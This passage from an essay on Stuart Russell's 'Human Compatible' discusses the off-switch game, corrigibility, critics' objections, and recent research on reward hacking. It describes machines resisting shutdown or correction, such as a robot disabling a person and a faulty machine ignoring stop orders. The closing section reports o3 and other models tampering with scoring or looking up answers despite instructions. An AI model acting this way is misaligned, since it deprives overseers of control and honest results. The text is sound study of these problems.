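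Peter McCluskey, in a book review on the forum LessWrong, doubted that the model was all that standard, since few experts seemed to be promoting it or defending it against Russell. A commenter replied that nobody had ever decided to use it, but that nearly all the field's algorithms, in search and logic as well as deep learning, rest on the assumption that some specification of the goal exists. The only exception the commenter knew of was research on human–robot interaction. This seems a good defence of the name, since an assumption can be standard because nearly everyone makes it, even if no one would argue for it.

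Russell's textbook supports the commenter. The first edition, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" that reached no firm conclusions. In the opening chapter of the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig tell students that the standard model is "probably not the right model in the long run". They explain the problem and a proposed solution, but admit that almost all the technical material in the book still belongs to the standard model, because almost all AI research does.

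According to the publisher's note in *Human Compatible*, more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use the textbook. Many future engineers could therefore encounter Russell's criticism of fixed objectives and his proposed alternative in the first week of their course, then spend the rest of it on methods that don't account for either.

### Three principles

The remedy changes one word in the definition of a good machine. Its actions should be likely to achieve our objectives, not its own. It has to work without being sure what those are, and Russell calls this uncertainty "a feature, not a bug". His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the book's three principles:

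1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The TED talk had "values" where the book has "preferences". The new word makes it clearer that the machine should serve what people want, and does not come with a moral code of its own.
2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." The word "initially" matters, because the machine should become less uncertain as it learns.
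3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

As McCluskey points out, these are guidelines for researchers, and Russell does not suggest anyone could type them into a machine. Philosophers later questioned the first guideline.

Russell writes that machines built this way "will necessarily defer to humans", meaning that they will ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off. He considers the off switch "the core of the problem of control" and offers a theorem about it.

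### The box in the attic

Suppose a household robot finds a box of old papers in the attic and considers throwing it out. It assigns a 0.7 probability to the owner being glad of the space, which would make throwing the box out worth +10, and a 0.3 probability to the papers being letters the owner treasures, which would make it worth −15. The robot can throw the box out, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the owner to let it go ahead or switch it off.

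- Throwing the box out is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for an owner who always judges correctly is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Waiting is best because the owner stops the robot only when the papers matter. Waiting beats acting by 4.5, which is the expected loss the owner prevents. If the robot were certain the action was worth +10, acting and waiting would both yield 10, so it would gain nothing by waiting.

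*The Off-Switch Game* proves the general result. If the person decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example from Russell's book, in which a digital assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its owner. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. On average, booking at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18.

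But owners make mistakes. Suppose the owner of the box gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever kind of papers it holds. Waiting is then worth 7(1 − *e*) − 4.5*e*, or 7 − 11.5*e*. This is more than the 2.5 that acting is worth only if *e* is below about 0.39. If *e* is 0.5, the owner's answer is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth 1.25.

The same sums show what happens as the robot becomes more confident that its owner wants the box gone:

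| Robot's confidence | Act now | Ask an owner who never errs | Ask an owner who errs 5% of the time | Asking is better if the owner errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.50 | 7.00 | 6.43 | 39% |
| 90% | 7.50 | 9.00 | 8.48 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.90 | 9.40 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.50 | never |

In general, the robot has an incentive to wait for its owner's decision only if the harm prevented by the owner's correct refusals is greater than the benefit lost to mistaken ones. The textbook's claim that a machine has a positive incentive to accept shutdown "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective" is therefore too strong. A robot that is 70 per cent confident is still uncertain, but it has no incentive to wait for an owner who is wrong half the time.

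*The Off-Switch Game* uses a more realistic model of error, in which people seldom make mistakes when a lot is at stake. It assumes that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with the value of the action, and E[π′] is the average of π′. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is very uncertain and the person's answers depend closely on what is good for them. It has less reason when it expects a large benefit or harm and the person is likely to overrule it. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues called the assumptions about the bell curve and the pattern of human error unrealistic,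 and set out to analyse the game without them.

An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't make a robot safe just by making it as uncertain as possible. In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, robots were most useful when they were exactly as uncertain as their evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made them more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew as they had more actions to choose from.

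### When the robot has learned enough

After a year in the house, the robot has seen its owner get rid of many such boxes, and it is 99 per cent sure about the next one. If the owner errs one time in twenty, acting is worth 9.75 and asking about 9.40, so the robot no longer asks. With an owner like this, it stops asking once it is about 97 per cent sure. The robot hasn't malfunctioned. It used to ask because the owner's answer was useful enough to justify asking, but now the expected loss from mistaken refusals is greater than the expected gain from occasionally saving a letter.

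This is often what people would want. A robot that asked about every box would be tiresome, and a self-driving car should not take orders from a small child riding in it. The danger is a robot that is confident and wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls this the problem of "fully updated deference". Alexander explains it in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) with a machine that has mistakenly learned the goal of filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It does not yet know the colour when its makers try to switch it off. On Russell's argument the machine should let them, because they know something it needs to know. But it would serve its goal better by refusing, finding out that the colour is red, and carrying on. Yudkowsky adds that a machine able to foresee this would defend itself from the start, while it was still uncertain.

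In replies that Alexander published, Russell said that a properly designed machine begins with a weak prior that rules out very little, and converges only gradually. It could be certain about paperclips only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He also applied the off-switch argument to the machine's refusal. If the machine plans only to keep watching, and this is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody needs to stop it. If there is any doubt, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it has the usual reason to ask.

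Yudkowsky answered that the machine would stop investigating well before it was certain, once more evidence was not worth the effort of gathering it. By then its average estimate of what people want might be far from the truth. Alexander did not feel able to decide between Russell and Yudkowsky, but he thought Yudkowsky was right if the machine could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nothing would correct, and that otherwise Russell was.

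That seems a fair summary, but the remedy is weaker than it suggests. People want an off switch mainly in case a machine has learned the wrong thing, and in that case Russell's machine may have no reason to let itself be switched off. People would hardly need the switch if the machine learned reliably enough to remove that danger.

Russell also replied that a nearly correct objective would be good enough. If a machine's objective were slightly wrong but people still got 99.9 per cent of the benefit of the right one, they would probably be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. This is true, but only because he measures the error by its results. An objective can look almost complete and still have terrible results, as his own 2014 argument about omitted variables implies.

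### Errors that more evidence will not correct

Five years before that exchange, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) had shown how a small programming mistake could produce such a machine. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for the assistance game.) Carey's machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. In one machine in ten, an error turns a minus sign into a plus, so the machine values the gamble at 2 or 54.

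The faulty machine has the uncertainty about the person's preferences that Russell calls for, but it ignores an order to stop because the gamble is better than the safe action or shutting down on every hypothesis it considers. One time in twenty, the machine is faulty and the gamble is really worth −50. These cases alone cause an average loss of 2.5, and the most that anyone can gain from the game is 2, so people would do better not to use the machine, whatever orders they plan to give.

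Carey then considered a machine with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. People can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which makes the game worth 0.9 to them. But a faulty machine will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can. Designers could reward it for shutting down, but then the machines that work properly would shut down too. They could instead make the reward exactly equal to what the machine expects to get by carrying on. This works if avoiding the button leaves the machine worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain.

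Carey recommended a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the machine were badly wrong. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within Russell's framework. The module would make the machine safer for reasons unrelated to the machine's uncertainty about its objective.

A machine can also have a bad prior without any coding error. Alexander retells an example from the book in which a robot gathers excellent evidence that someone values a paperclip at 80 cents, when the person actually values it at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that possibility, no amount of evidence will lead the robot to discover it. But a robot that considers every possibility learns only what this person thought of paperclips at one minute in one room. Russell says that no working system can yet solve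 this kind of problem, though he thinks current ideas in machine learning cover it in principle. Alexander found this "half-meaningless and half-reassuring".

Russell states this condition openly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he says that the robot's value to people depends on "certain assumptions about the support and bias" of its prior. The robot must have started with the truth among its hypotheses and must not have weighted them too badly. The three principles do not mention the prior.

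### Rational machines that still do not ask

Even a machine with no such faults may bypass the person it serves. In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), Garber, Subramani, Russell and three colleagues dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

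Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails without doing damage. New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. If the machine always asks, the user should say yes on the new system and no on the old, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The best arrangement therefore has the machine sometimes acting without permission, even though it and the user are perfectly rational and want the same thing.

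One solution is for the machine to tell the user what it knows. If it can tell the user everything, it can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues also found cases where a limited channel of communication made the machine defer less, and others where giving the user more information had the same effect. The user in their example is better off when the machine acts without deferring, but the result still contradicts the claim that such machines will necessarily defer.

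Neth raises two further difficulties. The first is that the machine may misread the person. Suppose the hotel booking is worth between −10 and +90, so the assistant is already 90 per cent sure that its owner would like it. Booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. If the assistant mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, it should book without asking.

The machine may also avoid the information. The off-switch theorem assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that revising beliefs exactly is computationally intractable, and that agents who follow some alternatives to expected utility theory, which give extra weight to the worst outcomes, will sometimes avoid evidence because it might mislead them. This is a little awkward for Russell, who in 2015 wanted machines to be averse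 to risk. Only some forms of risk aversion have this effect, so designers would have to choose the form carefully.

### Getting the goal into the machine

All these models assume a machine that already has the goal of serving someone's preferences, and engineers may not know how to build one. Modern systems are mostly neural networks, which engineers train by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a network towards behaviour that scores well. Alexander reports the objection from Yudkowsky's side that this process has no obvious place for an instruction to be uncertain about what people want. Researchers have had success with inverse reinforcement learning, for example in teaching a system to fly a model helicopter by learning from a skilled pilot, but in that case they wrote the system's model themselves and left it only a few numbers to fill in.

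Russell replied that the objection applies only to deep learning, and that engineers might combine trained networks with methods that are easier to program. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which combines a trained network with a conventional search through possible moves. Yudkowsky granted that engineers can give such a program a precise goal inside a game whose rules they know completely. But he thought nobody knows how to give a program a goal about real objects beyond its camera, let alone about a person's wishes.

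In 2022 Russell predicted that over the next decade the field would swing back from end-to-end deep learning towards modular systems built on logic and probability. That would have helped his remedy, because engineers could then write uncertainty about goals directly into the machine. In late 2026 the leading systems are still trained networks. What goals they have, if any, became a separate question when Russell spoke to the US Senate.

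McCluskey worried that the King Midas problem could return during training. A naive machine might predict that Midas would be happier if everything he touched turned to gold. If that prediction became the machine's objective, rather than a guess about his preferences, the machine would resist learning that he regretted the wish. McCluskey thought Russell's rules would make machines relatively safe if anyone could follow them, but gave them only "a 5% or 10% chance of being a good solution". He still considered them well worth researching.

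### Accepting the diagnosis without the remedy

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had spent two summers at Russell's centre, was more enthusiastic about the book than about its proposal. His 2019 review, *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, calls the book "a key tool for outreach" and praises its answers to common objections and its explanation of why machines would seek power and resources as a means to other goals. But Turner did not see how Russell's approach would deal with a machine that worked out everything about a person's behaviour and then stopped accepting correction. He also thought the approach required designers to get a series of components "right enough", including a model of human mistakes and a way of identifying the person the machine should learn from. If the machine identified something slightly different from that person, it might serve the "preferences" of something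 that was not a person.

Turner preferred a machine that predicts how highly someone would rate each action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. He expected its errors to do less damage, because it would not be pursuing a distant goal that gave it reasons to resist people. A commenter doubted this, since the machine would still have to learn what counts as long thought.

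Alexander valued the book partly for who had written it. He thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was openly weird, while Russell made the same danger sound normal. He could imagine his mother reading Russell's book and nodding along without being startled. He found the work on assistance games encouraging, but said that large obstacles remained, and referred technically minded readers to Yudkowsky's criticism. Turner and Alexander both wrote for readers who already worried about AI, so their approval of Russell's account of the problem is unsurprising. Their doubts about his solution carry more weight, because both wanted something like it to work.

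The two verdicts are consistent. The robot may stop asking too soon, its prior may leave out the truth, and training may give it a different goal. None of these problems weakens Russell's case against capable machines with fixed objectives, because that case does not rely on assistance games. Carey's faulty machine is itself an example of the danger Russell describes, because no evidence about the person can change what it does.

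Designers who can't state a complete objective may also be unable to list every hypothesis about it, or to write a correct rule for learning it from behaviour. Alexander objected to Russell that his approach just moves the problem "up a meta-level". Russell answered that writing a correct algorithm for square roots is real progress over guessing the root of one enormous number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But mathematicians can prove a square-root algorithm correct because they have an exact definition of a square root, and nobody has a comparable definition of what people want.

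Someone who accepts Russell's diagnosis but not his remedy could instead favour Carey's verified shutdown module or Turner's approval-seeking machine. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate safety objectives that always take priority over the machine's task. Like Carey's module, this design does not require the machine to be uncertain about its objective. The paper proves that no machine maximising a single stream of reward can meet all of a standard set of conditions for accepting correction in every environment where it can tamper with that reward. Part of this result may not apply to Russell's design, because his machine treats a reward signal as evidence of what people want and so has less reason to tamper with it. Russell and Norvig mention a more drastic option in their textbook. They write that if success in AI means that people lose control of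 their future, "perhaps we should stop work on AI", but then argue that better design can avoid the need to stop.

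## 2019 to 2021: reviewers, sceptics and AI ethicists answer the book

Alignment researchers mostly accepted Russell's diagnosis but doubted his remedy. Newspaper reviewers of *Human Compatible* tended to share his worry and say little about the remedy. The sceptics who answered Russell at length attacked the diagnosis, and several argued that a machine capable of the disasters he described would be too intelligent to cause them.

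### What the reviewers accepted

Ian Sample, in the *Guardian*, found the book convincing and called it the most important one on AI that year. Richard Waters, in the *Financial Times*, admired its rigour. Their praise was too general to show much about how they judged either Russell's diagnosis or his remedy. *Kirkus Reviews*, in an extract on the review site Book Marks, more specifically found "a strong case for planning for the day when machines can outsmart us", which accepts the worry without endorsing a particular plan. Matthew Hutson of the *Wall Street Journal* enjoyed the discussion of preferences that other reviewers skipped, including how to balance one person's wants at different times and whether anyone has a single self with coherent desires. Those are problems for the remedy, and he didn't say whether Russell had solved them.

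James McConnachie, in *The Times*, endorsed neither half of Russell's argument. He complained that Russell sidesteps consciousness, which might be crucial if machines are to have purposes of their own and not just mimic or obey ours. But Russell's diagnosis requires only capable machines that carry out bad instructions.

In the *Church Times*, the psychotherapist Mark Vernon shared Russell's worry but rejected his remedy. He presumed that the design was technically possible but doubted that it was humanly possible, arguing that doubt is hard to live with and that the people who can afford to build AI tend to have clearly specified goals. The first reason seems mistaken, because Russell's design puts the doubt in the machine, not in people. The second is stronger, because a company that wants a definite result has little obvious reason to pay for software that keeps asking whether anyone else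 wants it. Russell expects customers to punish the maker of a robot that cooks the cat, but that only helps when the customer is the one harmed.

John Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth, came closest to accepting both halves of Russell's argument. His review in Times Higher Education treats the three principles as a potential strategy, though he expected benevolent and unbiased machines to remain a challenge far into the future. But he described the danger as a machine that reinforces "its own goals" and out-evolves us, whereas Russell argues that the danger comes from goals that people supplied.

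Kanta Dihal, who led a Cambridge project on stories about AI, made a similar mistake in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (2020). She thought the book one of the clearest introductions to the subject, but she quoted Russell's statement that machines are beneficial when their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives and took it for a confusing definition of intelligence. Russell was defining a beneficial machine, and most of his remedy is that machines should pursue our objectives rather than their own.

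Even friendly reviewers who had the whole book missed part of the argument, so people who saw it only in a headline probably missed more. Dihal retells Russell's story of a World Economic Forum meeting where he guessed, strictly off the record, that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. In under two hours, the *Daily Telegraph* had published his remarks with pictures of Terminators.

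### Would a dangerous machine have common sense?

Russell restated the diagnosis in a *New York Times* op-ed in October 2019. In the extract quoted in The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), he saw the danger in machines that can use more information and look further ahead than people can. One of his examples was a climate control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides the best way is to reduce the human population to zero.

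On 31 October the newspaper published an answer by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, she argued that such a machine is a contradiction. She thinks of human intelligence as a tightly integrated system in which emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the ability to reason. If so, nobody will "insert" an objective into a generally intelligent machine. Its objectives will develop along with its other qualities, through life in human society and culture. Common sense, values and social judgment, "without which general intelligence cannot exist", will temper how it pursues them.

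She also doubted that a machine could combine human breadth with a computer's speed and precision. She drew on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered, "perhaps not". A person's neurons constantly do elaborate calculations, but no one can use them to add up a grocery bill. A thinking computer might likewise be unable to use its own arithmetic circuits. This is the weakest part of her case, because the computer could use a calculator, as people do.

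The claim about common sense is much stronger, and it would damage both halves of Russell's argument. If engineers can't insert objectives into machines, the standard model does not describe the machines he fears. His remedy also requires them to insert an objective, that of serving human preferences, which would be no easier. Mitchell admitted that she couldn't prove her view of intelligence, but she thought Russell's speculation was no better supported and could not serve as a basis for policy.

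Russell had already answered a similar argument in IEEE Spectrum. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had said that any program smart enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals would understand the problems it was causing people. Russell replied that the program might understand those problems perfectly well, but they would be "none of its concern" because they would involve things that people value and had left out of its goals. He compared it to a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as its driving improves.

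This answers Brooks, because a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. A confidence trickster understands people well and uses that understanding to rob them. It only partly answers Mitchell, who says that a machine will acquire values, and not just knowledge of them, as it becomes intelligent. Russell relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Mitchell could grant that and still expect the machines people build, which learn from human culture, to end up with roughly human goals. The dispute is therefore about whether competence and human values develop together in real systems, and neither Russell nor Mitchell had much evidence about that in 2019.

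### The meaning of intelligence, and the makers of machines

David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, wrote the most hostile review, for *Nature*. He accepted neither half of Russell's argument, although the extracts from his review on Book Marks call the book "a major stride in AI studies" and praise its discussion of how people misuse AI. He first objected that its account of intelligence is "dizzyingly inconsistent". Russell defines intelligence as instrumental rationality, or skill in choosing means to a given end. Leslie says that Russell then hedges and all but admits that this definition does not cover the full range of intelligence. Leslie also struggled to see any intelligence in the book's examples, which include a robot that cooks the cat, a system that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer, and another that asphyxiates humanity to make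 the oceans less acidic.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made the same complaint to Russell in 2020, in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*. Russell offered to give up the word "intelligent". He said that if it means behaving as we would wish, there is no problem, but nobody knows how to build a machine that does so. Engineers do know how to build an optimiser, he said, and he was describing what a very powerful one would do with the wrong goal.

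That seems right but incomplete. A machine that floods a valley drowns people whether or not it is truly intelligent. But Leslie's point still matters when we ask how the optimiser became so powerful. To give the whole world tumours, a machine would have to understand medicine, supply chains and the police. If that requires the wider kind of intelligence, and the wider kind brings judgment about ends, then Leslie and Mitchell are making the same objection and need the same evidence to support it.

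Leslie also argued that the real control problem is how to rein in the "triumphalist creators" who build increasingly autonomous machines based on the misguided definition of intelligence that Russell himself champions. He accused Russell of treating intelligence as an engineering problem, when it should make us reflect critically on ourselves.

Russell does discuss the makers, but in his own terms. In the conversation with Pinker, he borrowed the computer scientist Danny Hillis's suggestion of viewing the fossil fuel industry as if it were an AI system. On this view, a company resembles an algorithm that maximises a badly designed objective, such as quarterly profits, and its employees' preferences count for little. Russell said the industry had outwitted the rest of the human race on the climate. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people want energy, fossil fuels supply it most easily,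 and nobody has charged the users for the harm they cause. Both explanations are compatible with Russell's diagnosis, since the objective leaves out damage that nobody pays for. But Pinker's doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so the industry is poor evidence of what a superintelligent machine would do.

Leslie's charge is more damaging to Russell's remedy. A landlord's assistant that is uncertain about the landlord's preferences, asks good questions and always accepts correction would be a better tool for evicting tenants than a cruder machine. Russell's principles refer to human preferences in general, but whoever pays for the machine will usually decide whose preferences it learns. Leslie and Russell disagree about whether changing the design or changing who controls the designers would do more good, but a government could pursue both.

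Dihal thought too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about pressing matters such as algorithmic injustice and AI's energy use. She agreed with Scott Alexander's suggestion, quoted by Russell, that a couple of bright people should start on the problem, but she stressed "a few". Pinker went further, mocking the practice of multiplying a tiny probability of extinction by an enormous loss, which he said would equally justify precautions against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. He wanted clever people to work on climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

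Russell replied that he would worry about the gerbils too if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. He had already written about how distant the danger was in IEEE Spectrum, where he said that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, no one would wait until 2068 to act. These are good reasons to start early, but they don't show how many people should be working on the problem, which was all that Dihal disputed.

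### A robot with no will to power

Pinker and Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who led AI research at Facebook at the time, objected that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They compared intelligence to horns or claws, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to rule. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but machines have not been through that process. Even among animals, intelligence and dominance are only loosely linked. Orangutans are highly intelligent and mostly solitary, and female elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy.

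Pinker had argued much the same in a 2018 book, adapted in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*. He wrote that expecting clever machines to enslave us is like expecting jet planes to seize our cattle because they now fly better than eagles. In a conversation with Russell, he added that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it in the toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because evolution made it serve the colony.

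When LeCun posted his article on Facebook, Russell answered with a version of his coffee-fetching robot example. A person nearby might switch the robot off before it succeeds, but in this version the robot has a button that disables the person, and its best plan is to press it.

Let the coffee be worth 1, let *p* be the probability that the person switches the robot off in time, and let *c* be the reward the robot loses by pressing the button. Leaving the person alone is worth 1 − *p* and pressing the button is worth 1 − *c*, so the robot presses it whenever *c* is less than *p*. Russell's example leaves out this loss, making *c* zero, so the robot presses the button if there is any chance, however small, that the person will switch it off in time.

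Most of the sceptics' replies on Facebook argued, in effect, that *c* would be large. Zador pointed out that people retaliate, and might build robots solely to protect themselves from other robots. LeCun said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguard terms, which in this model would add a heavy penalty for pressing the button. He added that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single errand but not of a continuing job, such as keeping an office supplied.

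Russell's calculation and theirs are both correct. His proves that a machine needs no instinct for power to resist people, which refutes the argument from horns and elephants. Pinker's bee supports Russell, because it treats its own survival as a means and gives it up when another act serves the colony better. But Russell's example doesn't show that resistance would usually be a machine's best option. A penalty for disabling people covers only the methods that designers think of. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch and leave everyone unharmed, and Russell answered that this was one of the things he was trying to prevent.

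A later assessment, *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, found both sides confused. It argued that they should have debated how likely seeking power is to be the best plan, or one that training will produce, given a realistic environment and the objectives a machine might plausibly have. No one in the exchange tried to estimate this probability, and the reviewer doubted that anybody had significantly changed their mind.

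Philosophers have since attacked a neighbouring premise. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to a goal it has. If this is right, it weakens Russell's argument that a machine will resist having its objective corrected. It does less to weaken his argument about the off switch, because a robot switched off on its way to fetch coffee still has the goal of fetching it.

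### Brakes, bridges and Facebook

The sceptics' most practical argument is that engineers will find and correct bad objectives, as they do with every other technology. Pinker called Russell's scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands an instruction. He argued that engineers don't design a car only for speed, but also give it brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He also quoted Russell's own remark that civil engineers just call their work building bridges, not building bridges that don't fall down.

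Russell called the contrast between one goal and many a red herring. He argued that a machine's goals, however many it has, amount to one ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will be wrong wherever the designers left something out. Nobody's list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, but people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. As he had argued in 2014, a powerful optimiser will push omitted variables to extremes.

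Russell also doubted that testing would be enough. His example was Intel's Pentium chip, which went on sale with an arithmetic fault that extensive testing had missed. To test a very capable machine properly, he argued, engineers would have to simulate the world and every way the machine might use it. Pinker trusted the culture of safety, but Russell said that this culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, as he was doing.

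Pinker reasonably replied that the world is too complicated for designers to foresee everything a machine might do, but also too complicated for the machine to foresee everything people might do. He said the scenarios assume that the machine's plans work flawlessly while ours fail. Russell agreed that some feared scenarios are physically impossible, such as a computer that predicts a person's whole life to the millisecond. Still, the two tasks are unequal, because testers have to rule out every harmful plan and the machine has to find only one that works.

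LeCun's version relied less on foresight. He wrote that societies have always dealt with bad objectives by changing them, through education for children and laws for adults and companies, and that machines should be easier because engineers can change their objectives directly. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell thought this example supported his own argument, because LeCun had said that only extremely stupid people would put a wrong objective into a powerful system, yet Facebook, LeCun's employer, had done so with a system that reached billions of people.

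LeCun and Russell both described the same events accurately. Facebook chose a bad objective, used it worldwide, and later replaced it. LeCun expects people to correct future mistakes too, as they did when early jetliners lost wings. Russell fears that before people react, a mistake will do irreparable harm or the machine will prevent anyone from correcting it. So they disagree about speed and reversibility, the conditions Wiener attached to his 1960 warning. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, made a similar point when he tried to mediate on Facebook. He wrote that mistakes stayed local while agents were weak, but that as agents gain power, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time and warning to respond.

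Russell was less gloomy about the outcome than his opponents supposed. He told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because there would probably be early warnings, and people would then either solve the problem or restrict further development. Pinker ended by agreeing with most of Russell's assessment. They still disagreed about whether talk of extinction helps people notice the warnings or distracts them from better-established dangers.

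The remedy got little attention in either conversation. Pinker preferred tools that solve specific problems to any general machine with goals, which would make the remedy unnecessary. Bengio liked the idea that a machine should take account of its own uncertainty and act conservatively, so he is the only participant who clearly accepted part of both halves of Russell's argument. LeCun came closer to the remedy than he perhaps realised. He expected autonomous machines to have a trainable part in their objective, so that their handlers could teach them to behave without rewriting code. That resembles Russell's third principle, on learning from people, without the second, on uncertainty.

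### What happened when agents could game their tests

In 2019 these disputes were mostly about hypothetical machines. By 2025 researchers could watch language models work for hours on programming tasks, and found that the models sometimes cheated. They call this reward hacking or specification gaming, which means getting a high score in a way the system's developers and users didn't intend.

The evidence bears most directly on the argument about common sense. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, ran on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In some tasks o3 interfered with the scoring or looked up the stored answer instead of solving the problem. When testers asked it ten times whether one such plan was in line with what the user intended, it answered no every time. On the task where METR tried telling o3 not to cheat,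 the instruction made almost no difference. o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the testers presented the same task as help for scientists whose research had real-world consequences.

This counts heavily against the idea that a machine able to understand an instruction will carry it out as intended. Pinker had written that the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence, and o3 had that ability but cheated anyway. Mitchell can still defend her stronger claim by saying that o3 lacks human-like general intelligence. METR's human testers provide a little support for her, because they had a financial incentive to score well and METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. But the testers also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and occasionally used them. METR says they might have behaved more like the models without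 those options. The models may also have treated the tasks as puzzles in which any trick is fair, and METR could not rule out that o3 would behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

Models also cheat on tasks other than programming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of which involve no code. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that this training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170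 per cent.

That result fits the early steps of Russell's diagnosis well. Developers can't write down everything that makes a program good, so they reward a model for passing tests, and the model learns to pass tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes, much as Russell would, that such failures are a structural consequence of having capable models optimise a stand-in for what people want. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, prefers a narrower explanation. He sealed off the answers to a set of coding problems, and nearly every model still looked for them, especially on the hardest problems. He describes this as a shortcut learned in training environments where answers did leak, not a sign of intelligence. On his account, better environments might fix much of the problem.

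Either way, these agents differ somewhat from the machines in Russell's book. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, so it is probably repeating what worked in training. LeCun made the same point in 2019, when he said that engineers train AI systems in advance and the systems then carry out tasks without regard to the objective. He inferred that they could not depart from their original behaviour. The recent findings suggest that this offers less safety than he thought, because a bad habit can carry over from training into new tasks. But a habit of cheating is very different from a plan to stop people from interfering. The email assistant comes closest to testing for such a plan, and the highest average rates of gaming were in other settings. This evidence does little to settle whether capable machines will seek power.

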